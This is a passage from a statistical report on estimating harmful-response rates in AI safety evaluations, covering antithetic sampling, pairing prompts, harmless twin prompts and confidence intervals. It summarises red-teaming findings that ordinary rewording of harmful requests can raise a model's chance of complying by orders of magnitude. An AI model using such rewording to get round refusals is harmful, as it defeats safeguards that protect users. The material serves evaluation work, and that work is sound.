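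This result bears directly on failure rates. The expected number of correct responses is always ks, so a design can reach a ceiling of ks only if no block ever contains two correct responses, which is also the condition for the lowest possible variance. Evenly spaced codes therefore nearly achieved the block floor for correct answers on these puzzles. But the models had at most two billion parameters, and the outputs were no longer than 280 tokens. The tasks also had a compact symbolic vocabulary, chosen so that one solution would not appear in many wordings, whereas a harmful request can usually take thousands of forms.

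### Harmful texts in many small intervals

Evenly spaced codes work well when harmful texts fill one interval. Suppose instead that they fill m separate intervals of equal length, scattered at random along the range. The range contains M = m/p intervals of that length. If M is a multiple of the block size d, a block hits d different intervals, and the variance ratio, averaged over all possible arrangements, is

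(M − d)/(M − 1).

The table applies this to blocks of 20 at a harmful-output rate of 1%.

| Number of harmful intervals | Average variance ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.998 |

Dangerous prompts are likely to be scattered because a prompt's position depends mainly on its first few tokens, and the word that makes it dangerous often comes later. If users open their requests in 100 different ways before they name the topic, a single dangerous topic occupies at least 100 intervals, and sampling in blocks of 20 reduces the variance by almost nothing.

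A tester could reduce the scattering by having the generator write a topic label before each prompt, then deleting the label before sending the prompt. All prompts on one topic would then share a beginning and lie in one interval, so evenly spaced codes would balance the topics. But asking for labels may change which prompts the generator writes, so the tester would have to define the target distribution with the labels included.

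A tester can also group harmful texts together by choosing the order of the tokens. Amballa and colleagues used a random order and suggested placing tokens with similar meanings side by side. Any order gives exact samples, even one that changes after every token, as long as it doesn't depend on the code point. A tester could sort the candidates at each step by how likely they are to lead to a harmful text, if a classifier that needs little compute can predict this. No one seems to have published a test of such sorting on harmful prompts.

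### Mirroring every token separately

A sampler can also draw a separate uniform number u for each token and use 1 − u at the same position in the second text. This works for the first token. Once the two texts differ, the model assigns different probabilities to the next token in each, so mirrored numbers no longer select opposite continuations.

Antithetic sampling can even be worse than independent sampling. Suppose a text begins with A or B, equally often, and is harmful if the second token is X, which has a 10% probability after either one. One text in each pair begins with A and the other with B. If X occupies the top tenth of the range after A and the bottom tenth after B, either both texts in a pair are harmful or neither is. The correlation is then 1, and the variance is twice that of independent sampling. This can happen because samplers often list tokens from most to least probable,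 so a token's position in the range depends on the text before it.

Li and colleagues tested a related design that uses Sobol' points to spread the numbers evenly at each token position. It needed fewer responses than independent sampling but more than evenly spaced codes for whole texts. They explain that the design spreads out the choices at each position rather than the texts as a whole.

A study of model compression also found no benefit from mirroring separate choices. In *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, Helcig and Alistarh (2026) searched for the best number of bits to store each of 252 layers of a language model. At every step, their method averaged over four random assignments of bits to layers, which were either independent or formed two mirrored pairs. They compared the two versions by the compressed model's perplexity, which measures its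 average uncertainty about the next token of a text (lower is better).

| Text collection | Independent | Mirrored pairs | Range over five seeds, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 15.61 | 15.97 | 15.57 to 15.98 |
| C4 | 24.29 | 24.63 | 24.24 to 25.23 |

Helcig and Alistarh conclude that antithetic sampling hurts because mirrored assignments are less diverse. Their evidence is weak. They ran the mirrored version with only one seed, and the differences of 0.36 and 0.34 are smaller than the largest differences between seeds, 0.41 and 0.99. They also measured the quality of a search's final result, not the variance of an estimated average.

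### Mirrored noise and learned pairs

Diffusion models are easier to pair because negating their Gaussian starting noise leaves the distribution of the images unchanged. Jia and colleagues measured the correlation between the pixels of the two images in each pair. The last column shows the correlation for negated noise after they subtracted the average image to remove features that all images share, such as the outline of a face.

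| Model and images | Independent noise | Negated noise | Negated noise, average image removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency model, cats | 0.02 | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Diffusion model, small everyday images | 0.05 | −0.76 | −0.86 |
| Diffusion model, churches | 0.08 | −0.62 | −0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, text prompts | 0.05 | −0.47 | −0.54 |
| Diffusion model, faces | 0.25 | −0.34 | −0.78 |
| DiT, 32 kinds of object | 0.26 | −0.07 | −0.45 |

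They proved that a correlation of exactly −1 requires f(z) + f(−z) to be constant, which means f is an odd function plus a constant. Their measurements suggest that the networks inside diffusion models come close to this, although nobody trained them to.

The benefit depends on what the tester measures in the image. For brightness, contrast and similar statistics, Jia and colleagues found that independent sampling would need 3 to 136 times as many images for an equally narrow interval. For errors in reconstructing damaged photographs of faces, the factor was only 1.3 to 1.8. They report small gains for automated ratings of image quality and how well the image matches its text prompt, because the rating models are strongly nonlinear. A classifier for harmful images is probably more like these rating models than like a measure of brightness. If it rarely flags an image, the floor for pairs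 also applies.

Their construction extends to blocks of more than two samples. The tester draws K independent noise samples, subtracts their average from each and multiplies the results by √[K/(K − 1)]. Each sample then has its original distribution, and any two samples in the block have a correlation of −1/(K − 1). Blocks of eight did about as well as pairs in most of their tests, and much better in the test on the brightness of faces.

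A study of cell images supports the results on pixels. In *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Image Generation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted how cells look after a drug treatment, using a model that adds random noise throughout generation. Negating all of that noise gave correlations between −0.52 and −0.77 and reduced the variance of the average image by a factor of 1.8 to 4.3, compared with the 2.1 to 4.4 that the correlations alone would imply. Wu and colleagues measured the variance with only three seeds, so the individual measured factors are rough.

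Researchers have also added mirrored noise to models that produce text. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) perturbs the internal representations of a model that reads images and text, and pairs each perturbation with its negation. Both members of a pair follow the perturbed model's distribution, so a safety test built this way would estimate the failure rate of a slightly different system from the one people use.

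Testers can pair Gaussian noise in ways other than negation, because any rotation or reflection of a standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution as the original. In *Antithetic variates in higher dimensions*, del Baño Rollin and Lázaro-Camí (2009) proposed replacing −z with Az, where A is the rotation or reflection that makes the covariance within a pair as low as possible. Their algorithm improves A during the simulation, using the gradient of the outcome and some added randomness to escape poor solutions. They proved that the estimate is asymptotically normal, with the same variance as if the best A had been used from the start. The estimate stays unbiased as A changes if the tester fixes each A before drawing the noise it transforms.

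In *Adaptive Antithetic Sampling for Variance Reduction*, Ren, Zhao and Ermon extend the idea to more general samplers, which they train to reduce variance while keeping the estimate provably unbiased. They give training methods with and without gradients, and report lower variance in statistical inference and in training generative models.

Learning a pairing for harmful outputs would be much harder. A harmful-or-harmless verdict has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the 2009 algorithm would need a graded score. Without gradients, the tester has to learn from observed failures. At a failure rate of 1%, both responses fail in an average of one in 10,000 independent pairs, so the tester would need a very large number of pairs to discover which transformations avoid these double failures.

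### Pairing the tested model's responses

The same samplers can couple the responses of the model under test. The tester sends one prompt several times and generates the responses from evenly spaced codes. This reduces response variation, which pairing prompts does not affect.

The gain can be large because some prompts can fail often even when failures are rare overall. In the concentrated case from earlier, 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 1%. If the harmful responses to each dangerous prompt fill one interval of length ½, two codes half a unit apart always give exactly one harmful response. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 responses in this case.

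| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one response each | 0.315 points |
| 500 prompts, two independent responses each | 0.385 points |
| 500 prompts, two evenly spaced responses each | 0.313 points |

Coupling reduces the variance of the 500-prompt design by 34%, but only to 1% below that of using 1,000 different prompts, which is again the largest reduction pairs can achieve. Coupled responses are therefore useful mainly when prompts are scarce or expensive, as with Anthropic's 61 malicious coding requests.

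Evenly spaced codes would help most when the tester wants the failure rate on a single prompt. In the hacking exercise that Claude Mythos 5 attempted 43 times, the observed rate of 21% has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. If the codes that lead to failure formed a single interval, using 43 evenly spaced codes would reduce the standard error to at most 1.2 points. The actual reduction would probably be far smaller, because a hacking exercise involves long sequences of actions and replies from outside systems, which the tester's random numbers don't control.

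Short refusals are a more promising case. Many begin with one of a few stock phrases, so the first tokens may determine whether the model complies. If so, the refusals occupy only a few intervals. When a model reasons at length before it answers, whether it complies may depend on tokens hundreds of positions later, which would scatter refusals over a huge number of intervals.

Long texts also use up the digits of the code point. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so one code can distinguish at most about 9 × 10¹⁵ texts, and a paragraph or two of ordinary prose may have a probability below 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵. The sampler must then continue with fresh random numbers. The samples remain exact, and little of the gain is lost because the texts in a block have usually diverged by then.

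Coupling responses requires more access than an ordinary evaluation. At every step, the tester needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens and has to control which one the system picks. The model's developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model. Commercial interfaces generally return finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Some accept a random seed, which could allow a tester to repeat random numbers but not to mirror or shift them. Testers can still couple prompts without this access, because they can generate them with an open model and send the finished text to any system.

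Coupled responses give a valid estimate of an average but not of every other quantity. For example, evaluators sometimes report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who samples 100 responses independently has a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the 100 attempts use evenly spaced codes and the codes for harmful responses form a single interval, exactly one attempt always succeeds, so the estimate would be 100%.

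### Steps that change the distribution

All these designs are exact when the tester uses every text that the sampler produces. But generators produce some empty, garbled or off-topic prompts, and testers filter them out. The target distribution then covers only valid prompts, and how the tester handles the invalid ones determines whether the estimate stays correct.

Discarding a whole pair because one member is invalid can severely bias the estimate. Suppose prompts are invalid when u is below 0.1 and the model fails when u is above 0.99. The true failure rate among valid prompts is 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. If each pair uses u and 1 − u, the partner of every failing prompt has a value below 0.01 and is invalid. Dropping both members therefore removes every failing prompt, and the estimated rate is zero.

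The tester can avoid this by redrawing only the invalid member from fresh, independent uniform numbers until it is valid. Each member then follows the distribution of valid prompts exactly, although the redrawn members no longer offset their partners. Alternatively, the tester can drop the invalid member, keep its partner and divide the number of failures by the number of valid prompts. This leaves a slight bias that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

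Removing duplicates also changes the distribution, because a common prompt should count more than a rare one. Suppose half of all traffic is a single harmless greeting, and the other half consists of distinct prompts, of which 2% produce harmful outputs. The true rate is 1%. A sample of 1,000 contains about 500 greetings and ten failures. Removing the duplicates leaves ten failures among about 501 prompts, so the estimated rate is 2%. To save effort, the tester can instead run each distinct prompt once and weight the result by the number of times the prompt was drawn. Methods that sample texts without replacement need similar corrections, and Li and colleagues note that these corrections can have high variance.

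Many safety tests use an attacker model that converses with the tested model and adapts to its replies. The tester can still generate pairs by giving the attacker a separate uniform number for each choice in one conversation and the mirrored numbers in a second. Each conversation then has exactly the right distribution, even though its later messages depend on the replies. But the two conversations diverge after the first reply, so the mirrored numbers soon stop producing opposite strategies.

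Exactness fails if the result of one conversation influences the other. An attacker that remembers what worked in the first conversation will be more dangerous in the second, which then no longer follows the target distribution. Stopping early also biases the estimate. Suppose the rate of harmful outputs is 20%, the two conversations in a pair never both produce one, and the tester skips the second conversation whenever the first does. On average, each pair then contains 0.4 harmful outputs in 1.8 conversations, for an estimated rate of 22%. With independent conversations, the same rule would give 20% in a large sample, because the skipped conversations would be no safer than average.

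## Pairing prompts that already exist, and the bias of written opposites

In many evaluations, the tester draws prompts from a *prompt bank* instead of generating new ones. A prompt bank is a fixed collection, such as AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts arranged by risk category, or StrongREJECT, the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used. Some banks come from real use. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), for example, used safety-related prompts from an anonymized sample of ChatGPT traffic. A tester can pair the prompts in a bank without a sampler and without bias, as long as the partners also come from the bank in the right proportions. Opposites that a person or a model writes to serve as partners usually don't meet this condition.

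### Using every prompt as a partner exactly once

An evaluator can sample a pair from a bank of N prompts by drawing one at random, each with probability 1/N, and looking up its partner in a fixed table. If every prompt appears exactly once in the table as a partner, the partner is also equally likely to be any of the N prompts, so the estimate of the bank's failure rate is unbiased. This kind of table is called a *permutation*, and any permutation keeps the estimate unbiased.

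Other tables can cause severe bias. Suppose the tester pairs every prompt with the safest one in the bank. If that prompt never fails, no pair will contain two failures, but the estimate will on average be half the true rate.

Liu and Xu (2018), in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent Using Antithetic Sampling*, built such a table for training classifiers. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model using a few training examples at a time, and they wanted each example to have a partner that pushes the model in a different direction. Their algorithm goes through the examples in order, assigns each one the most opposed example still available, and removes that partner from the list. Because no partner is used twice, the table remains a permutation, but examples late in the order get whichever partners are left.

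A tester who wants a failure rate can sort the bank by predicted risk, without this kind of search, and pair the prompt at rank r with the one at rank N + 1 − r, so that the riskiest goes with the safest. If the ranking matches the true prompt-level failure probabilities, the rearrangement inequality guarantees that no other permutation gives a lower covariance. Choosing partners at random can't improve on it either. Casarin and colleagues describe how early work on antithetic sampling used a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, which implies that any pairing rule that keeps both members uniform amounts to picking a permutation at random. The covariance under such a rule is an average over permutations, so it can't be lower than the covariance under the best one.

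Suppose half the prompts in a bank fail 40% of the time and the other half never fail, so p is 20%. With a correct ranking, every risky prompt has a safe partner, so the two never fail together. The covariance is 0 − 0.2² = −0.04, the variance of a single outcome is 0.16, and the variance ratio is 0.75, the lowest possible for binary outcomes at this failure rate. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls from 1.26 to 1.10 percentage points.

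The permutation rule assumes that all prompts in the bank count equally. If some should count more, the tester can treat the bank like a template slot by ordering the prompts by risk and mirroring the uniform number that selects a prompt.

### What a wrong ranking does

A wrong ranking affects only the variance of the estimate and never biases it, because reverse-rank pairing is a permutation whatever the order. In the example, if a is the share of risky prompts whose partner is also risky, the variance ratio is 0.75 + a/2.

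| Where the ranking puts the risky prompts | Risky prompts with a risky partner | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All in one half | 0% | 0.75 |
| 90% in one half, 10% in the other | 18% | 0.84 |
| 80% in one half, 20% in the other | 32% | 0.91 |
| Evenly throughout | 50% | 1 |
| All in the top and bottom quarters | 100% | 1.25 |

The second and third rows assume that the order within each half is random. A ranking damages the estimate if it puts risky prompts at both ends or gathers them all in the middle. A completely reversed ranking does no harm, since it produces the same pairs.

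Survey statisticians ran into the same problem. In 1968, Singh and colleagues proposed selecting pairs of units at equal distances from the two ends of an ordered list, which works perfectly if the values follow a straight line. *Systematic Sampling for Non-Linear Trend in Milk Yield Data* (Pandey and Kumar, 2014) compared this method with taking every kth day, using curves fitted to five records of daily milk yield. Taking every kth day had the lower variance in four of the five. Yields tend to rise after calving and fall later, so the two ends of a record aren't necessarily opposites.

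Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested how well a classifier can rank prompts by risk. They collected five responses to each AIR-Bench prompt from two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They trained the classifier on these results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, then collected 150 new responses to each prompt. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that went on to fail at least once, or 2.54 times as many as a random tenth would. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 1.87 times as many.

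Ranking the prompts by length was simpler but unreliable. The longest tenth contained 1.64 times the average number of newly failing prompts for Gemma but only 0.82 times for Qwen. A tester who pairs long prompts with short ones might therefore reduce the variance for one model but gain nothing for another.

Even the better ranking would help only a little. Suppose that, when a whole bank was ranked, the failure rate in the top tenth was 2.54 times the average and fell by a constant factor from each tenth to the next. Pairing opposite tenths would then achieve about 43% of the largest possible reduction in variance. At Qwen's overall failure rate of 7.5%, this would lower the variance by about 3.5%, compared with 8% for a perfect ranking. Gemma's failure rate was 0.63%, so even a perfect ranking could lower the variance by only 0.6%.

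Broadwater and Broadwater needed more than 28,000 responses per model to train their ranking. For Qwen, those responses had already given a failure rate of 7.50%, almost the same as the 7.54% from the 150-response run, so a tester who has collected that many has little left to estimate. It takes less work to get a ranking from an earlier version of the model or from an existing classifier. The same risk score can also be used in stratified sampling or as a control variate, and a later section compares both with pairing.

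### Running the whole bank

If the tester runs every prompt in the bank once, pairing cannot improve the estimate. The estimated rate is the number of failures divided by the number of prompts, N, and neither number depends on how the tester pairs the prompts.

A complete run also eliminates the error that pairing is supposed to reduce. When a tester draws k of N prompts without repeats, the error from the choice of prompts is proportional to

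c(k) = √{(N − k) / [k(N − 1)]},

which Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, used to analyse shortened benchmarks. At k = N this factor is zero. The mathematics in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) leads to the same conclusion, that no randomness remains once the evaluator has labelled every item.

Both analyses treat each item's score as fixed. When responses are random, response variation remains even when every prompt is run. In the example where half the prompts fail 40% of the time, prompt variation is 0.04 and response variation is 0.12. A complete run of a 1,000-prompt bank therefore estimates the bank's rate with a standard error of √(0.12/1,000), or 1.10 percentage points. This equals the best result for 1,000 prompts in opposite pairs, because a complete run balances every risky prompt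 with a safe one.

Pairing can therefore help only when the tester runs part of the bank, and a fair test compares it with a random subset drawn without repeats. The table shows this comparison for the same bank, using a correct ranking and pairs also drawn without repeats.

| Share of the bank that the tester runs | Variance with opposite pairs, relative to a random subset |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 0.75 |
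| 10% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1 |

Running the whole bank doesn't remove all uncertainty if the bank is itself a sample. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as draws from a much larger, unseen population, and *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty from seeing only part of a collection and the uncertainty that arises because the collection is a sample. If the 1,000 prompts were drawn independently from a month of traffic, the standard error for the rate in that traffic would be 1.26 points, even after a complete run. Matching the prompts afterwards can't reduce this error because they have already been drawn.

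Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, a different way to choose part of a bank. It draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few inexpensive models score closest to their average over a larger pool. On 44 text benchmarks, using BestRand to choose a fifth of the items gave an average error of 1.73 percentage points, compared with 2.11 for ordinary random subsets.

Unlike a permutation, this kind of selection doesn't give every prompt the same chance of inclusion, which could be a serious problem for rare failures. Suppose a bank has 100 prompts, the inexpensive model fails on one of them, and the tester wants a subset of ten. A subset with that prompt has a failure rate of 10%, while a subset without it has a rate of 0%, which is closer to the bank's 1%. The method would therefore leave the prompt out unless every candidate subset included it.

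### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

A tester could write an opposite instead of finding one in the bank. Safety researchers already have many sets of paired prompts. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. *Membrane* (2026) calls such pairs the established method for testing over-refusal, a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Language models now write many of the pairs. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 200 harmful prompts, each with a "harmless mirror prompt" on the same subject.

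These pairs show whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. A model that behaves badly on one member will usually behave well on the other, which makes the pairs resemble antithetic ones. But antithetic sampling needs both members to have the same distribution, as U and 1 − U do, and a harmless twin is distributed differently from the harmful request it came from.

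Let p′ be the failure rate on the written twins. The mean of a pair then has expected value (p + p′)/2, so its bias is

(p + p′)/2 − p = (p′ − p)/2.

If p is 2% and p′ is 0.5%, the estimate centres on 1.25%, more than a third below the true rate, so the model looks safer than it is. Collecting more pairs narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 10,000 pairs, a typical 95% interval would run from about 1.10% to 1.40%, far below the true 2%. With 500 pairs, the typical error, including the bias, is 0.83 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 1,000 independent prompts.

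The apparent variance can even be zero. Suppose a model always responds harmfully to the harmful member of each pair and never to its twin. Every pair then has a mean of 50%, so the standard error computed from the pairs is zero. The estimated failure rate is 50% with no apparent uncertainty, although the rate on harmful requests is 100%.

Röttger and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting results for safe and unsafe prompts separately. GPT-4 refused all but one of their 200 unsafe prompts in 2023, a failure rate of 0.5%. Pooling these prompts with the 250 safe ones would have given 0.2%, since complying with a safe request does no harm. They also caution that the unsafe prompts are not a comprehensive safety evaluation, because they mainly serve to check the results on the safe ones.

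Flipping a coin to decide which member of each pair comes first doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate depends on the sum of the two outcomes, which is the same in either order. The coin flip does give both positions the same failure rate, (p + p′)/2, but this is the rate for an equal mixture of harmful requests and harmless twins, which is not the distribution the tester set out to measure. Shuffling worked for the blocks of twenty topics because those topics together made up the target distribution.

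Written twins are valid if the target distribution includes them in the same numbers as the original prompts. If a bank contains 200 harmful requests and their 200 twins, matching each prompt with its counterpart is a permutation of the bank, so the pairs give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate over all 400 prompts. A developer might want that rate for some purposes, but it isn't the failure rate on harmful requests.

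Small edits can also change failure rates when both versions are legitimate test questions. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to questions from ten language datasets, usually changing the correct answer. Models did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25% on some datasets, although the experts weren't trying to make the questions harder. Averaging the two versions would have understated performance on the original test by half the gap.

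### Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning

Pairing each prompt with a paraphrase instead of an opposite doesn't ensure that the two have the same failure rate, even though they ask for the same thing. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 for 25 rewrites of each StrongREJECT request, without asking it to make them more effective, and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each version. They found that ordinary rewording can shift this probability by several orders of magnitude.

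One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table gives the probability of a harmful response to the original and to the most harmful of its 25 rewrites.

| Model | Original | Most harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B responded worst to a version that asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", a wording that barely resembles a jailbreak. Rewording had a similar effect on other requests. When Angell and colleagues collected 100 responses per prompt for 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the most harmful rewrites.

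These comparisons select the worst of 25 rewrites, so they exaggerate what a tester would see with one rewrite chosen at random. They also don't give the average failure rate over all rewrites, which is p′ in the bias formula and could be higher or lower than p. But they show that similar meaning is no evidence that p′ equals p.

Rewriting also changes the prompts in more systematic ways. In one StrongREJECT request, the user wants to dispute a card charge to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. Grok-3's version leaves out the word "trick", which makes the request sound more innocent. Grok-3 also refused to rewrite four of the 313 requests because they concerned biological hazards. A tester who kept only complete pairs would drop those four requests from the evaluation, and they may be among the most important.

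### Weighting the rewritten prompts

If the tester knows how common each prompt is among the originals and among the rewrites, weighting can remove the bias. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x under the target distribution and Q(x) its probability as the second member of a pair. Multiplying the outcome of each second member by P(x)/Q(x) gives a weighted outcome with mean p, because prompts too common among the rewrites count less and those too rare count more.

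Angell and colleagues use the same formula for responses. They sample from a version of the model modified to be less safe, and weight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and modified models. The modified model must be able to produce every response that the original can.

The corresponding condition for prompts rules out pairing each harmful request with a harmless rewrite. If the rewriter makes every harmful request harmless, no harmful request appears as the second member of a pair, and weighting cannot correct for this.

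Even when the condition holds, weighting can do more harm than good. Suppose 10% of prompts in the target distribution are risky and fail 20% of the time, while the rest never fail, so p is 2%. If only 2.5% of the rewritten prompts are risky, p′ is 0.5%. Each risky rewrite then gets a weight of 0.1/0.025 = 4, and the others get about 0.92. The weighted outcomes average 2%, matching p, but their variance is 0.0796, about four times that of the original outcomes.

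| Method, for the same number of responses | Bias | Variance relative to independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both members, no weights | −0.75 points | 0.63 |
| Average of both members, second one weighted | 0 | 2.5 |
| First members only, rewrites thrown away | 0 | 2 |

The unweighted average has a lower variance only because it estimates a lower rate. With weights, averaging the two members of each pair equally does worse than discarding the rewrites, even though the tester has already collected their responses. Giving the rewrites less influence in the average would lower the figure to about 1.6, still well above that of independent prompts. Negative dependence can't make up the difference, because at a failure rate of 2% it can reduce the variance only slightly.

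The probabilities are also hard to obtain. A tester can compute P(x) for prompts from a template with known frequencies or from an open language model, but nobody knows the probability of an individual prompt in real traffic. Q(x) is even harder to compute, because the tester must add up the chances of reaching x from every original that the rewriter could have turned into it.

### Accepting or rejecting each rewrite

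The Metropolis rule, a standard tool in simulation, avoids the need for Q(x). It requires a *reversible* rewriter, which turns x into y with the same probability as it turns y into x. An example is a program that swaps one role-play frame for another in both directions. The tester proposes a rewrite y of the first prompt x and accepts it with probability

min[1, P(y)/P(x)].

If the tester rejects the rewrite, the second member of the pair is x again.

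This rule keeps the target distribution because it makes moves in the two directions equally common. If t is the probability of proposing y from x, the probability of starting at x and moving to y is

P(x) × t × min[1, P(y)/P(x)] = t × min[P(x), P(y)].

Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so each prompt gains as much probability from the others as it loses to them. The rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the tester needs to know how much more common one prompt is than the other, but not how common either is overall.

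The drawback is that the tester runs the same prompt twice whenever the rule rejects a rewrite. Suppose 5% of prompts are risky and fail 40% of the time, so p is 2%, and the rewriter replaces each risky prompt with a safe version. If the safe versions are as common as the originals, the rule accepts every rewrite and the variance ratio is 0.98, the lowest possible. If they are a tenth as common, the rule rejects 90% of the rewrites of risky prompts. Most risky prompts are then paired with themselves, and the variance ratio rises to 1.35. The design has lower variance than independent sampling only if the rule rejects fewer than 5% of these rewrites.

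Language models are seldom equally likely to rewrite x as y and y as x. Grok-3 dropped the word "trick" from the request about a refund, but it would be unlikely to add the word to a version without it. A more general form of the rule, due to Hastings, corrects for this by multiplying P(y)/P(x) by the probability of rewriting y as x and dividing by the probability of rewriting x as y. A tester could compute both probabilities if the rewriter were an open model. But if the rewriter only turns harmful requests into harmless ones, the probability of the reverse step is zero, and the rule rejects every rewrite.

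When all prompts in a bank have equal weight, P(y)/P(x) is 1 for any two of them, so the rule accepts every exchange between them. It rejects any text from outside the bank because that text has zero probability under the bank's distribution. Reverse-rank pairing is a special case in which the exchange is fixed in advance and never rejected.

### Comparing the first and second members

A tester who isn't sure that a pairing method preserves the distribution can compare the failure rates of the first and second members. If both follow the target distribution, the two rates differ only by chance. Pairs in which both members fail, or neither does, contribute nothing to the difference. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first member fails and c the number in which only the second does. If the rates are equal, the statistic

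z = (c − b)/√(b + c)

lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, provided that b + c isn't very small. This is McNemar's test.

With 500 pairs, a p of 2% and a p′ of 0.5%, the tester would expect about 10 failures among the first members and 2.5 among the second. The expected z is about −2.1, so the test would detect the problem only slightly over half the time. The tester would need about 870 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. In the example where one member always fails and its twin never does, the test would detect the difference almost immediately, even though the standard error of the estimate is zero.

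Passing the test is weak evidence that the pairing is sound. When double failures are rare, the expected size of z is roughly the size of the bias divided by the standard error of the estimate. The test would therefore miss a bias of one standard error 83% of the time, and a bias that large would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 83%. The tester should publish the difference between the two rates with its own confidence interval, so that readers can see how large a bias is consistent with the data.

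The tester also has to keep the original order of each pair. If the tester randomises which member comes first, the two positions have equal failure rates by construction, so comparing them can't detect bias. The result applies to only one model, since a rewrite that leaves one model's failure rate unchanged may raise another's. If the rates differ, the first members alone still give an unbiased estimate, from half as many prompts.

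## Computing a valid interval from paired or blocked prompts

A pairing that preserves the target distribution gives an unbiased estimate of the rate, but the estimate still needs a margin of error. The ordinary interval assumes that all prompts are independent, which is false within a pair or block. The blocks are independent of one another, so the tester can treat each block as one observation.

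### One observation per block

Suppose an evaluation has B blocks of d prompts each.

1. Divide the number of failures in each block by d to get the block's failure rate.
2. Average the B block rates to get the estimate p̂.
3. Add up the squared differences between the block rates and p̂, and divide by B − 1. Call the result S².
4. Report p̂ ± t × S/√B.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. It is close to 1.96 when there are many blocks and larger when there are few, because S is also uncertain with few blocks.

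Jia and colleagues calculated their intervals for pairs of images from the variance across pair averages. They proved that the coverage of these intervals approaches the nominal level as the number of pairs grows.

For pairs, the tester needs only three counts. If K₁ of K pairs contain one failure and K₂ contain two, the squared standard error is

(K₁/4 + K₂ − Kp̂²) / [K(K − 1)].

The table applies this to four possible results from 500 pairs.

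| Pairs with no failure | One failure | Two failures | Estimated rate | Standard error from pairs | Ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 180 | 10 | 20% | 1.18 points | 1.26 points |
| 490 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0.313 points | 0.315 points |
| 491 | 8 | 1 | 1% | 0.344 points | 0.315 points |
| 495 | 0 | 5 | 1% | 0.445 points | 0.315 points |

In the first row, independent prompts would produce about 20 double failures, so seeing only ten suggests that paired prompts offset each other. The formula gives a variance of (45 + 10 − 20)/(500 × 499) = 0.00014, or a standard error of 1.18 points. With t = 1.965, the interval runs from 17.7% to 22.3%, compared with 17.5% to 22.5% from the ordinary formula. At a failure rate of 1%, just one double failure raises the standard error by about 10%.

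The clustered standard error that Miller recommends is the same calculation with B in place of B − 1. He describes it as a sliding scale between uncorrelated and perfectly correlated questions, but it works equally well when the correlation is negative. It also handles blocks of unequal size, which arise when the tester drops invalid prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that computes clustered standard errors from a table with one row per item, so a tester mainly has to record each prompt's block. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. For blocks of equal size, dividing by B − 1 removes the bias in S².

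### How many blocks to use

With a single block, B − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined. The scatter of outcomes inside the block doesn't measure how much the design has made those outcomes offset each other. Splitting a finished block into smaller ones doesn't help either, because the pieces depend on each other.

Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, describes a conflict between getting an accurate estimate and knowing how accurate it is. For a fixed number of prompts, larger blocks can improve the estimate but leave fewer independent observations from which to calculate its error.

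The earlier example, in which a prompt fails only when it combines one particular topic with one particular tone, shows the trade-off. The table shows 1,000 prompts divided into blocks of different sizes, with p = 1%. The margin is t times the true standard error.

| Design | Standard error | t | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent prompts | 0.315 points | 1.96 | 0.617 points |
| 100 blocks of 10 | 0.300 | 1.98 | 0.595 |
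| 50 blocks of 20 | 0.292 | 2.01 | 0.587 |
| 20 blocks of 50 | 0.287 | 2.09 | 0.602 |
| 10 blocks of 100 | 0.286 | 2.26 | 0.647 |
| 5 blocks of 200 | 0.285 | 2.78 | 0.792 |
| 2 blocks of 500 | 0.285 | 12.7 | 3.62 |
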